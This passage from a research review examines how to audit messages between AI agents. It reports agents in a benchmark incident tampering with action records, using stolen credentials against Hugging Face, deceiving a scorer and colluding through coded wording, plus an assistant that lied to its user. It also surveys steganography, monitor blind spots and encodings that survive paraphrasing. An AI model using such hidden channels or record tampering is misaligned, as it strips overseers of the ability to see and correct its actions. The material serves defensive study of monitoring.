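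These agents had no authorised channels between them, so a log of such channels would have been empty. The researchers worked from a copy of the board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI estimates that the copy contained at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages that passed through the same internal service. Agents also shared some files through outside services.

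To check the two records against each other, the researchers drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, although the transcripts had gaps and covered only a little over 90 per cent of it. Any auditor with both kinds of record can run the same check.

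Some agents tried to edit or delete messages, but the researchers saw no attempt succeed. The record of actions was less reliable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent made the record show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, and more careful tampering would have been harder to spot.

A complete log can also contain a great deal that nobody reads. Most entries on the board were fragments of files that agents had converted into letters and digits. The researchers identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, but ran or inspected far fewer. A text channel can carry anything that can be written in characters, including compressed archives, which are as unreadable as latent vectors until someone unpacks them.

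### Rules, judges and human readers

The simplest monitor is a set of rules, such as search patterns for particular words. METR's researchers used patterns to sort the board's entries by type. For the week of the incident, they counted 37,386 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,261 questions or requests, and 6,716 results. Rules take little compute and always classify the same text the same way, but they miss ideas expressed in words they don't cover.

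A judge model can handle rewording. It receives a message, some context and a written question, such as "Does this message concern Hugging Face?" The researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, as the judge and estimated from its classifications that the attack made up roughly 60 per cent of the board's traffic by the afternoon of 11 July. The judge could not reliably distinguish attempts to trick the benchmark's scoring program from attempts to alter logs, so the researchers merged those two categories.

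Sol made worse mistakes on open-ended work. It overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. About 5 per cent of the agents in the incident were copies of Sol. The researchers noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out.

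Judges do better on narrow questions about what a text states. In *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?*, Guey, Jahangir and colleagues (2026) had two judge models read 180 randomly chosen records of AI assistants at work. The judges agreed in 179 cases on whether the assistant had told its user about a message meant for another AI, and in 151 on whether it had understood that message before acting. Fixed rules did about as well as the judges on the first question. The judges jointly confirmed 44 of the rules' 45 positive results and 105 of their 106 negative ones. Their agreement doesn't establish that they were accurate, since both judges can make the same mistake.

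Human reviewers therefore need to read a random sample of the messages the monitor passed, as well as the ones it flagged. On a board with 63,000 messages, a judge that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones gives reviewers about 600 false alarms to read. In the Hugging Face investigation, even spot checks were hard because the judge's reports ran to more than a thousand pages and the messages made little sense out of context.

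### Reading a message as its receiver does

The first message on the main board was "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that wrote it was asking for help because the flaw it had to exploit produced output that no other part of the program used. METR reports that agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately, and suggests that they shared the necessary context because they were the same or similar models working on the same or similar tasks.

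The human readers lacked that context. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Agents also gave ordinary words special meanings, such as calling an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its task's answer illegitimately. A rule that searched for talk of cheating would have missed the word.

Under the conditional measure of usable information, the monitor needs the receiver's background knowledge K. An auditor can supply some of it by showing the judge everything the receiver had read by then. But Sol had such material when it started adopting the agents' point of view, so more context can make a judge less independent even as it improves comprehension.

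A monitor may also be worse than the receiver at decoding messages. Guey and colleagues gave four models a search task on a simulated message board, where one page held a note from one AI to another containing a reference code the user had asked for. Half the notes were in plain English and half in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The models recovered the code in 511 of 512 sessions with plain notes and 135 of 512 with encoded ones. The totals imply that Sol accounted for at least 118 of the 135 and Qwen 3.5 for at most two. If Qwen monitored messages sent to Sol, it would miss some that Sol could read.

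The gap may overstate the difference in ability because the task didn't specify whether the user wanted the code decoded, and Qwen often copied out the encoded letters. An auditor can at least see that a ROT13 message is scrambled and set it aside for decoding. Steganography removes that clue because the message looks ordinary.

### Comparing a message with what its sender knew

A monitor with access only to a message can't detect what the sender left out. To find omissions and lies, it has to compare the message with the information the sender had, which an experimenter can control.

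*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) compared AI traders' public comments with their private information in a prediction market. Three yes-or-no facts determined whether an imaginary company would make a profit of more than 1 million. Each of three traders knew one of the facts, or two in the hardest version. They took turns buying and selling two kinds of shares, one that paid out if the company made that profit and one that paid out if it didn't. With each trade, the trader wrote a private note that only that trader could see later, and in about half of the markets also posted a public comment. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared every comment with the trader's private facts and labeled it as revealing the fact, withholding it, or stating the opposite.

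Private notes averaged 83.5 words and public comments 40. This gap is weak evidence of concealment, because traders had to justify their trades in the private notes. The judge's labels are more informative, and Galanis analysed 13,189 of them with a statistical model. Some traders received a summary of earlier markets, which included the finding that public comments had made no difference to accuracy. For these traders, the odds of withholding or lying rather than revealing were about 2.4 times as high. Telling traders to maximise their profit over the whole market instead of the current round made no detectable difference.

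The odds of withholding or lying were also lower in rounds 3, 6 and 9 than in round 1, by about half in round 3. Galanis concludes that the models were responding to round numbers that stood out (3, 6 and 9) instead of planning ahead. Markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, and a trader loses nothing by revealing its fact after its last trade, so planning could explain why traders revealed more in a market's final round. It wouldn't explain why they also revealed more in round 6 of nine-round markets, when the trader whose turn it was still had a trade to come, or why the traders who went first and second did not reveal more on their own last turns. A judge's label of "withheld" compares a message with what the sender knew, and doesn't establish that the sender planned to deceive.

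The statistical model places revealing, withholding and lying on one scale, so a positive coefficient could mean more silence, more false statements, or both. An auditor should count omissions and false statements separately, because a false statement can mislead the receiver while an omission leaves it uninformed. Another limitation is that the judge was the same model as some of the traders.

Allowing comments did not measurably improve the final prices. The receivers may have ignored the comments, distrusted them, or already learned the same information from one another's trades. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a message replacement test that swaps one trader's comment for another's while keeping the trades the same.

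### From a message log to scored claims

An auditor checking a text log for world-model content starts with a list of declared variables, such as whether dock 3 is occupied, which reviewer is on duty, and whether the current run is a test. A judge then goes through the log and, for each claim about a listed variable, records the sender, the receiver, the time, the claimed value, and the exact words that support it. The quotation guards against invented claims, because a program can check that the words occur in the message. Guey and colleagues required their judges to quote this way, and their software also checked that each quotation came from the right channel and point in the session.

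Each claim then needs two comparisons, with the facts at the time and with the sender's input.

| Message about dock 3 | Sender's input | Actual state | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free" | Camera shows it free | Free | True, and known to the sender |
| "Free" | Camera shows it occupied | Occupied | Contradicts the sender's input |
| "Free" | Outdated image shows it free | Occupied | Error from stale input |
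| "Free" | No view of the dock | Free | A guess, or content from elsewhere |
| No mention | Camera shows it occupied | Occupied | Not disclosed |

The fourth row deserves follow-up in a system of narrow modules. If a module without a camera is repeatedly right about the dock, the auditor should trace its earlier inputs to find where the information came from. The last row isn't necessarily a fault, since the planner may not have needed the information.

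The result must include the judge's accuracy. Suppose people read 500 random messages and find 50 claims about the dock. The judge reports 45, of which 40 are correct. Its precision, the share of its reports that are right, is 40/45, or 89 per cent. Its recall, the share of real claims it finds, is 40/50, or 80 per cent. An auditor who reported only precision would leave out the ten claims the judge missed.

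The extracted claims also provide a baseline for detecting unstated content. The auditor trains one reader to predict a variable from the claims alone and another to predict it from the full messages. If the second reader does better on new messages, either the judge missed some claims or the wording carries information beyond the stated claims.

A claim about how the world changes needs a different record, with a condition and a predicted result. For example, the auditor treats "A dock stays locked for ten minutes after a delivery" as a prediction about every later delivery and scores it against what happens.

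### What the Hugging Face log established

The board contained several claims of this kind. The agents worked in containers, isolated software environments that sometimes reset without warning, and they exchanged theories about the cause. One agent blamed memory shortages, until others reported resets when memory use was low. Another claimed that resets came at regular intervals and predicted when the next wave would come, but it didn't arrive. Agents then set up automatic messages to record when resets happened. The best-known theories were wrong, but they were still explicit models of change that agents shared in text and tested against later events.

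The agents' most influential shared belief was about the system testing them, and it was also false. Many had tasks they couldn't solve in the intended way. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed a scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained this way. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive a reader that didn't exist. A test that measured only accurate information about the scorer would have given this belief no credit, even though it explains much of what the agents did.

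Some messages drew on a model of the receiver. Agents recruited others for experiments that would probably ruin the recruit's own task, and one argued that its recruit was already "poisoned" and so had no score to lose. Claims about people were rarer in the published examples. One agent considered emailing a researcher for access to a private dataset and asked the board for consent, but ethical objections stopped the plan. In the cases the researchers saw, agents that explained why they wanted to alter their records mentioned the automated scorer, never human readers.

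The evidence about aims comes mainly from the transcripts, because agents wrote reasons there that they left out of their messages. Sol classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in task solutions or records of other runs, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 per cent of them. The researchers didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and they found the two leading motives hard to tell apart. Still, their own reading of selected passages supports the conclusions that most agents hoped to find clues about the scorer on Hugging Face and that agents often recognised the attack as outside their task. At least one refused to take part for that reason.

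The researchers also couldn't establish why some agents thought that Hugging Face hosted parts of the benchmark, or how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. Many agents stopped abruptly early on 12 July, so nobody knows how they would have used what they found. The researchers had no access to the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact their report, though METR states that no unacknowledged redaction mattered to its conclusions.

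The researchers needed transcripts to match messages to their writers, because anyone could post on the board under any name. One agent admitted to impersonating another by accident. At least 19 agents later adopted cryptographic signatures and sent 429 signed messages.

### Asking modules to report what they read

A module that finds a message meant for another could act as an extra monitor. Guey and colleagues tested this with the simulated board described above. Some notes were harmless, and others asked the receiving AI to do something against the user's wishes, such as cancel a reservation and hide the cancellation. In half of the sessions, the user's request included the sentence "Tell me if you encounter messages addressed to other AI agents." The table shows how many of the 128 sessions in each cell led to a report that identified another AI as the intended recipient.

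| Note | Request to report | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 2 | 16 |
| Plain | Yes | 116 | 127 |
| ROT13 | No | 2 | 0 |
| ROT13 | Yes | 70 | 70 |

One sentence made a large difference. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 16 of the 128 harmful plain notes, and no other model reported any. Counting any mention of an incoming message as a report raises the total across all models to 36.

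The averages for encoded notes don't show how much the models differed. With the request, Sol reported all 64 encoded notes, Gemini 3 Flash 56, Qwen 13 and Claude 7. Claude's count is weak evidence of its willingness to report, because its provider's filter blocked most of these sessions. Guey and colleagues put the average effect of the request at 53.1 percentage points for harmless encoded notes and 54.7 for harmful ones. Depending on what the unfinished sessions would have produced, the effect could be anywhere from 38.3 to 77.3 points for harmless notes and from 36.7 to 78.1 for harmful ones.

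The request also caused some false reports. On pages with no message, the rules detected a report in 7 of 128 sessions where the user had asked for reports, and in none where the user had not.

An assistant's silence about a message is hard to interpret. In eleven sessions with plain notes, an assistant recorded in its private notes what the message asked and whom it addressed, then gave its user a correct answer without mentioning the message. Some of these assistants had decided not to comply and may have considered the matter closed. In another session, Qwen posted the user's private filename on the public board, as the note had asked, and then told the user that the name had stayed confidential. A monitor that read only the final answer would have found nothing wrong, so an auditor should compare what modules report with what they do.

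### Whether written reasoning stays readable

Text logs are most useful when they include the reasoning behind each message, but this depends on models continuing to reason in words people can follow. The Hugging Face transcripts provide recent, mixed evidence from very capable models. One agent, deciding whether to end its own run early for the others' benefit, wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The grammar is broken, but the meaning is clear to a reader who knows the situation. In other passages, METR marked phrases that its researchers could not interpret. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty passages verbatim, and most of the agents were copies of one model, so the published sample can't show how common such phrases are or whether they are becoming more common.

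In their reasoning, agents often wrote openly about faking evidence for the scorer. They went to great lengths to alter the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning. The researchers don't know why. One of their suggestions is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning, so the agents may not have learned to worry about a scorer reading it. If that is right, a different training decision could make this openness disappear.

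Readable reasoning can also be incomplete. Guey and colleagues compared two matched sets of 32 sessions in which assistants took notes on a page containing a harmful plain message. In the first set, the assistants took ordinary notes. In the second, they also had to record the author, the audience and any requested actions. The notes showed an understanding of the message in 3 sessions of the first set and 26 of the second, but the number of reports to the user rose only from 3 to 5. The fuller instructions may have directed the assistants' attention to the message as well as bringing out what they already understood. Either way, an auditor can't assume that a module missed something just because its notes omit it.

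### Text or latent messages

Advocates of latent messages can argue that text is less transparent than it seems if people can't read a thousand pages of analysis, agents compress their files and invent vocabulary, and a written account omits much of what a model has understood. Designers who choose text would then be giving up the efficiency of systems such as LatentMAS for a weak safeguard. Text also doesn't stop modules from sharing knowledge, and a probe can measure a declared variable in a latent message with less effort than a person needs to read a long log.

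The main argument for text is that an auditor can find content in it without knowing in advance what to look for. Nobody would have declared "belief in a scorer that reads transcripts" as a variable before the Hugging Face incident. The researchers found this belief because agents had written about it, and could then search for it in other transcripts. With latent messages, they would have needed a probe for a belief they hadn't yet thought of, or an activation oracle, which might have reported a belief the agents didn't hold. Existing filters and moderation tools also depend on text.

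On present evidence, text is better than latent vectors when an auditor may need to reconstruct what happened, though it is a poor guarantee that nothing went wrong. Liu's compromise, a hybrid of latent vectors and text, keeps some of that advantage, but how much depends on what the text contains. If the agents in the Hugging Face case had used a hybrid like HyLaT, with most of the reasoning in the vectors, the researchers would have had the agents' requests and results but lost most of the evidence about why the agents made those requests.

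## Content encoded in ordinary wording

Steganography hides information in a message that looks ordinary to anyone without the right key or convention. *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) illustrates the problem with two prisoners who want to plan an escape. All their letters pass through a warden, who will put both in solitary confinement if any letter looks coded. They therefore need letters that look ordinary to the warden but carry hidden information. In a modular AI system, the sender and receiver correspond to the prisoners, and the monitor corresponds to the warden.

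### Why reading the messages may not be enough

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats the warden's job as a statistical test of whether a message has hidden content. Let P(m) be the probability that a sender with nothing to hide writes message m, and Q(m) the probability that a sender with hidden content writes it. Security is perfect when P(m) = Q(m) for every message m.

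A monitor flags some messages and passes the rest. If F is the set it flags, its false-alarm rate is P(F), the probability that an innocent message falls in the set, and its detection rate is Q(F). When P and Q are the same,

Q(F) = P(F),

whatever F contains. A monitor that flags 1 per cent of innocent messages will also flag 1 per cent of the messages with hidden content. A cleverer judge or a longer list of search patterns changes which messages are in F, but the two rates stay equal. As Cachin (1998) put it in an earlier version, the monitor has no advantage over guessing without seeing the message at all.

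The receiver can still learn a great deal from the message. Q(m) is an average over everything the sender might hide and every secret the pair might share, but the receiver knows which secret applies, and for that secret the message depends on the hidden content. Encrypting the message about the door hid the answer, but a monitor could still tell that something was hidden. With perfect steganographic security, the monitor cannot tell even that, however much computing power it has.

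Most real encodings will fall short of perfection, which gives the monitor a limited advantage. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies a standard bound to groups of AI agents:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2).

Here ε is the relative entropy between P and Q, which measures how much the two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of messages, so a monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most that distance. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to √(ε/2). If ε is 0.005, the limit is 0.05, and a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent can detect at most 6 per cent of the messages with hidden content.

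That calculation is for a decision about one message. If a sender writes many messages independently and the monitor judges them together, their relative entropies add up. For a hundred messages with an ε of 0.005 each, the total is 0.5 and the limit rises to 0.5, so the same monitor might detect hidden content up to 51 per cent of the time. A monitor with a long log can therefore detect an imperfect encoding, though the bound doesn't guarantee that it will. A longer log doesn't help against a perfect encoding, because the total relative entropy stays at zero.

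### What the limit assumes

The sender and receiver need a secret that the monitor lacks, such as a key, a convention or a private instruction. Without one, the monitor could apply the receiver's decoding rule to every message and look for sensible results. In a modular system, the secret might be in the modules' private prompts or memories, or it might be a convention the modules developed while training together.

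The sender must also be able to imitate innocent messages. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that perfect security requires some assumption about the source of those messages. Its systems work for sources with finite memory, whereas Cachin had treated each innocent message as independent of earlier ones. Exact imitation would be very hard for people but is easier for language models, because a model's own probabilities define the distribution of its ordinary text. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, notes that perfectly secure schemes for language models already exist, but they require the two parties to share a key.

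A monitor that looks for statistical anomalies also needs the distribution of innocent text. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out that this requirement is circular for language models' reasoning. To collect innocent examples, an auditor would already have to know which texts hide nothing. Strange wording is a poor substitute, because it can be a harmless by-product of training and encoded text can look entirely normal.

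The limit applies only to a monitor that has no evidence besides the messages. An auditor has more evidence if they can replay a message to different readers, or change it and observe what the receiver does.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues assume that a sender hides information for a purpose, so the information should eventually affect what the receiver does. They give the same message to the receiver and to a trusted comparison reader of similar ability that doesn't know the code. The steganographic gap is the difference between the usable information that each extracts about a declared variable X:

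Δ = I_rec(M → X) − I_sen(M → X).

The label "sen" stands for "Sentinel", their name for the comparison reader. They also extend usable information so that an auditor can measure the gain in accuracy or any other score instead of the reduction in log loss. Suppose a message raises the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent and the comparison reader's from 50 to 60. The gap is 40 − 10, or 30 percentage points. Dividing this by the receiver's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which means the comparison reader misses three-quarters of the benefit.

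The method has three conditions of use:

1. The auditor can intercept the message and replay it to both readers.
2. The auditor can score the readers' responses in a controlled setting, without letting them cause irreversible effects.
3. The hidden content affects those responses within the period of the test.

Written reasoning usually meets all three conditions. A message that tells a warehouse planner to behave differently next month would fail the third, and its gap could be zero this week.

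In one experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained language models to track a coin through a series of flips, and rewarded some of them for replacing "heads" and "tails" with code words in their reasoning. A model trained on the larger of two codes became 52 percentage points more accurate when it read its own reasoning. The comparison reader, trained on the same task without a code, gained only about 4 points, as implied by a normalised gap of 0.92 (the difference between the two readers' gains, divided by the first reader's gain). A reader trained on the smaller code knew half the code words and gained 37 points, which reduced the gap to 0.29. The gap was about zero when the same model served as both readers.

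This result shows that the measure detects a code when one reader knows it and the other doesn't. It is weaker evidence about hidden messages, because unexplained code words in a coin problem would look odd to anyone. The gap measures how private the content is, and an auditor has to judge separately whether the message looks innocent. The same model also sent and received the messages, so the experiment didn't test communication between separate modules.

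### How the reader and the task change the gap

A comparison reader may fail simply because it is weak or hasn't had enough time to think. When Anwar and colleagues made readers spend more tokens thinking about the coded coin problems, the readers worked out the code more often and the gap shrank. A weak reader can also make the gap negative. On other problems, where the reasoning was mostly readable, a 3-billion-parameter model gained more than the 14-billion-parameter receiver because the smaller model had done worse without help.

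A positive gap therefore means that the message contains something this reader couldn't use, whether or not the sender meant to hide it. A deliberate code becomes more plausible if the gap remains with several capable readers. Underestimating the receiver causes the opposite error. A receiver that recognises the test could do badly on purpose, lowering its measured gain and hiding the code. Anwar and colleagues think this would be hard to do convincingly if the receiver didn't know how well the comparison reader would perform, but they haven't tested their method against a receiver that tries.

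The choice of task matters as much as the choice of reader. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues gave the receiver the original reasoning and gave the comparison reader a copy with the words scrambled by ROT13 and the numbers intact. When the task was to answer the question, the gap stayed near zero because the numbers were enough. When the task was to detect phrases the experimenters had inserted into some of the texts, such as "I am in evaluation mode", the gap rose sharply as they scrambled more words. An auditor who tested only for answers to the question would have missed a self-related variable in the same messages.

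Anwar and colleagues suggest using a set of tasks based on specific threats. For the warehouse, an auditor might test each message for the dock's state, a worker's location and whether the current run is a test. These tasks would still not cover variables that nobody thought to declare. Their advantage over counting hidden bits is that the gap depends on how useful the hidden content is for the task. A single bit that changes an important decision can produce a large gap, while a long hidden message that is useless for the task produces almost none.

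### Loan summaries that any reader could use

Anwar and colleagues ran an experiment like the earlier example, in which a summary's tone hints at nationality. A model wrote a summary of a loan application and then used only the summary to predict the decision. In the data, the lender always rejected English applicants and always accepted Welsh ones. A rule based on income and expenses would have predicted only about 70 per cent of decisions correctly. Training rewarded negative summaries of English applicants and positive summaries of Welsh ones, and penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model predicted about 90 per cent of decisions correctly.

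The experimenters then compared this model with an untrained copy. Both readers received the application with the nationality removed, with or without the summary.

| What the readers had to predict | Trained model with summary | Untrained copy with summary | Trained model's gain | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan decision | 88% | 88% | 11 points | −1.00 |
| Nationality | 44% | 46% | 0 points | 0.00 |

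For the loan decision, the steganographic gap of −1.00 implies that the untrained copy gained about 22 points from the summary, twice as much as the trained model. Both finished at 88 per cent, so the copy gained more because it started lower. A reader could take a gloomy summary as a sign of rejection without any private convention. The gap was negative even though the summary contained information that affected the decision.

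The result for nationality is harder to interpret. Neither reader could predict nationality from the summary, despite the experimenters' efforts to find a prompt that worked. But nationality completely determined the decision in this dataset, so a reader told that "rejected" meant English and "accepted" meant Welsh could have predicted nationality as accurately as it predicted the decision. The summary therefore contained the information, but the readers lacked the rule for extracting it. The normalised gap in that row is set by convention, because calculating it would require dividing zero by zero.

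The gap between the two readers can be zero even when a message has content. This can happen because both readers understand the message equally well, because neither reader received the right instructions, or because the auditor chose an unrelated task. An auditor should therefore report each reader's gain alongside the gap. The auditor could tell from the gains, but not from the gap alone, that the summaries revealed the loan decision.

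More training might also have changed the result. Anwar and colleagues based their experiment on earlier work by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model first used a tone that anyone could interpret and, many training steps later, switched to a private scheme with a positive gap. A single test early in training would have missed that switch.

### Comparing a partner with an outsider

The steganographic gap measures what a reader can extract when an auditor asks for it, but a receiver might be able to decode a message and never act on it. Denamganaï's partner-outsider test examines the receiver's actions by changing a message's wording while keeping its meaning. The change should not affect how the receiver acts if it relies on the stated meaning, but may if it relies on a code in the wording.

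The auditor takes the prompt that the intended receiver, or partner, received during a logged run, and samples its actions with the original message and with a paraphrase. The auditor then repeats both steps with an outsider. This is a new instance of the same model with the partner's role and the public history, but without its private instructions, notes or memory. For a reader r, the effect of rewording message m as m′ is

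L(r) = average of ½ Σ |p_r(a | m) − p_r(a | m′)|,

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. If a seller lowers its price in 90 per cent of replays with the original message and 20 per cent with the paraphrase, and otherwise holds it, the effect is 0.7. The test result is

L(partner) − L(outsider).

Denamganaï also subtracts the difference between two sets of replies to the unchanged message. Otherwise, the model with more random replies would seem more sensitive to wording.

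This is a stricter form of positive listening than responding to any change in the message. The message replacement tests described earlier change wording and meaning together, so they can't show which one the receiver used.

Denamganaï ran the test in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers. Two of the sellers could share a bonus, a private code or both. One of these two, the speaker, sent scripted messages. In markets with a code, a surface feature of those messages signalled whether its partner should hold or lower its price. Each market lasted ten simulated hours. Two Claude Haiku 5.5 monitors also looked for collusion. One read only the speaker's messages, and the other read every seller's.

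| Market | Partner-outsider gap (95% interval) | Flagged by monitor of speaker | Flagged by monitor of all sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.015 (−0.086 to 0.042) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.012 (−0.126 to 0.095) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated intention | −0.100 (−0.224 to 0.000) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.590 (0.411 to 0.748) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
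| Code, with a stated intention that agrees | 0.480 (0.317 to 0.640) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Code, with a stated intention that disagrees | 0.525 (0.298 to 0.737) | Same markets as above | Same markets as above |

The gap was 0.59 with the code alone and close to zero in the markets without a code. In an earlier run of the coded market, rewording had an effect of 0.615 on the partner and zero on the outsider. The result for openly stated intentions is less clear, because its interval only just reaches zero and the outsider may have been slightly more sensitive to the paraphrase than the partner. The outsider did respond to what the speaker said in those markets, though only a little, which suggests that a zero gap isn't simply due to the outsider ignoring messages.

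The monitor that read only the speaker's messages answered "no" in all 50 markets. The script drew those messages from the same distribution in the coded market and in the one with neutral messages, so no monitor could have used them to tell these two markets apart. But the monitor also missed intentions that were stated openly in the messages it read.

The monitor that read every seller raised nine false alarms in the ten markets without collusion and flagged the fewest markets when the pair used only a code. The false alarms may have been responses to real attempts to coordinate, because the sellers talked openly about price floors even though nobody had told them to collude. The monitor still gave no evidence of the private channel and never named the two sellers who shared it.

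### What the partner-outsider test can miss

The test can't detect a code carried by meaning. Suppose a seller signals what its partner should do by choosing between two truthful remarks. A faithful paraphrase preserves which remark the seller chose, so the partner acts as before and the gap is zero. Denamganaï proves this for any pair of listeners whose actions depend on a message only through its meaning. The test also can't detect collusion through a shared bonus if the sellers don't need messages to coordinate.

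The experiment was an easy case. One model played every seller, the prompt defined the code for the partner, and paraphrasing reliably destroyed it. The colluders also didn't know about the test. Agents that knew could authenticate their messages and ignore any edited version. The test changed only the latest message, so it could miss a convention spread over earlier ones.

Paraphrases that change the meaning could also produce a gap, even without any hidden code. A model judged that 151 of 160 paraphrases in the later markets kept the original meaning. However, the same model had written the paraphrases, and it had recognised only 13 of 16 pairs known to have the same meaning.

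A positive gap shows that the partner uses a private convention, which may be harmless. The agents on the Hugging Face message board gave "poisoned" a special meaning that most outsiders wouldn't know. If a paraphraser replaced it with "contaminated", that could change how an agent familiar with the term acts without changing how an outsider acts. An auditor who finds such a gap still has to learn what the convention means and what the agents use it for.

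### Rewording as a check on written reasoning

Paraphrasing can also test whether a model hides information in its own reasoning. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* describes an experiment with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic collected reasoning that led to correct answers and had another model reword it, then trained one copy of the original base model on the unchanged reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If a code in the wording helped the first copy, the second should do worse. The second copy did no worse, which Anthropic presents as "some evidence" against hidden reasoning.

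Anwar and colleagues report that Anthropic is the only leading developer to have published a check of this kind. The latest use they describe is in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. They also tested the check's assumption that paraphrasing removes an encoding and leaves the useful content intact.

The researchers trained models to recognise six encodings of nationality in loan summaries. Each encoding used formatting, word choice and grammar, or the meaning of the summary. Before the summaries were paraphrased, the models read every encoding correctly and so predicted every loan decision. The researchers used two paraphrasing prompts, one adapted from Anthropic's for ordinary text and one with instructions to disrupt possible hidden channels.

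| Where the encoding was | Accuracy after mild paraphrasing | Accuracy after aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Formatting, two encodings | 100% and 96% | 61% and 74% |
| Word choice or grammar, two encodings | 84% and 50% | 38% and 52% |
| Meaning, two encodings | 100% and 100% | 95% and 100% |

Mild paraphrasing removed only one encoding completely. Aggressive paraphrasing worked better against encodings in formatting and wording, but both encodings in the meaning survived. Aggressive paraphrasing also damaged the legitimate content of 16 per cent of the summaries in a sample that a judge checked. One paraphrase changed an annual expense into a monthly one, multiplying it by twelve. Others replaced exact figures with vague descriptions, which made risky applications look better.

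Both possible outcomes of Anthropic's check are therefore ambiguous. Equal performance could mean that the reasoning contained no code or that a code survived the paraphrasing. Worse performance after paraphrasing could mean that the paraphrasing removed either a code or useful reasoning. The base model also has to learn any code from a limited number of examples. If it can't, the two copies will do equally well even if the original model relied on the code.

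Anwar and colleagues show that paraphrasing can miss a code, but not how often it would do so in practice. They deliberately planted their encodings in a setting that offers many ways to express a judgement. Codes that emerge during training may be less tidy and easier to disrupt, and mathematical reasoning, for which Anthropic designed its original prompt, leaves less room for variation in meaning.

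A developer can also use a small drop in performance after paraphrasing to set a rough upper bound on a code's benefit. If paraphrasing removes at least a fifth of the benefit and accuracy falls by one point, the code added at most five points. The developer needs evidence that the paraphraser would remove that share of an unknown code's benefit, and the share could be zero for a code carried by meaning.

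The steganographic gap was positive for all six encodings, with the trained reader beating a comparison reader by 27 to 52 points. The setup made a gap easier to find, since the experimenters already had a reader that knew each code and a task that depended on it. One gap was also inflated because the comparison reader had learned from short lists and struggled with long, analytical summaries. Its accuracy rose from 47.8 to 65.2 per cent when it first rewrote the summaries in its own style.

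Developers can also paraphrase every message as a precaution. Denamganaï cites earlier work in which paraphrasing limited the tested encodings to about three bits per kilobyte of text. But in another study Denamganaï cites, codes optimised to survive paraphrasing still conveyed a single bit correctly more than 90 per cent of the time on one set of problems.

A paraphraser can translate a code instead of trying to destroy it. Anwar and colleagues trained one on the coded coin problems, rewarding it for reducing the gap while preserving the receiver's answers. It nearly eliminated the gap by making the reasoning more useful to the comparison reader. This suits an auditor, who gets a readable message without depriving the receiver of information. However, training such a paraphraser requires a declared task and access to a receiver that knows the code.

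### Content that only a related model takes up

Some content in a model's output affects only closely related models. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which they gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers acquired the same trait, even when the researchers had filtered out references to it. They didn't observe the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models.

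The two models had not agreed on a code, and the teacher could pass on its preference for owls without intending to hide it. The numbers could carry this preference because both models started from the same weights. A person or an unrelated model could examine the numbers and find nothing about owls.

The student acquired the trait by training on the numbers, so the effect is most relevant to systems that train one module on another's outputs. It isn't evidence that a module would acquire the trait from reading a message once. Replaying the numbers to two readers without training them could therefore miss the effect. An auditor could instead train a copy of the receiver's base model and an unrelated model on the messages, then compare how their behaviour changes. If only the copy develops a preference, that preference reveals something about the sender and is therefore a self-related variable.

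Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher and compared how well other models could recover a secret from the result. The gap between readers was smaller when the comparison reader was based on GPT-4.1 than when it was based on the newer GPT-5. They suggest that related models may interpret text in similar ways, but stricter safeguards in GPT-5 could also explain the difference.

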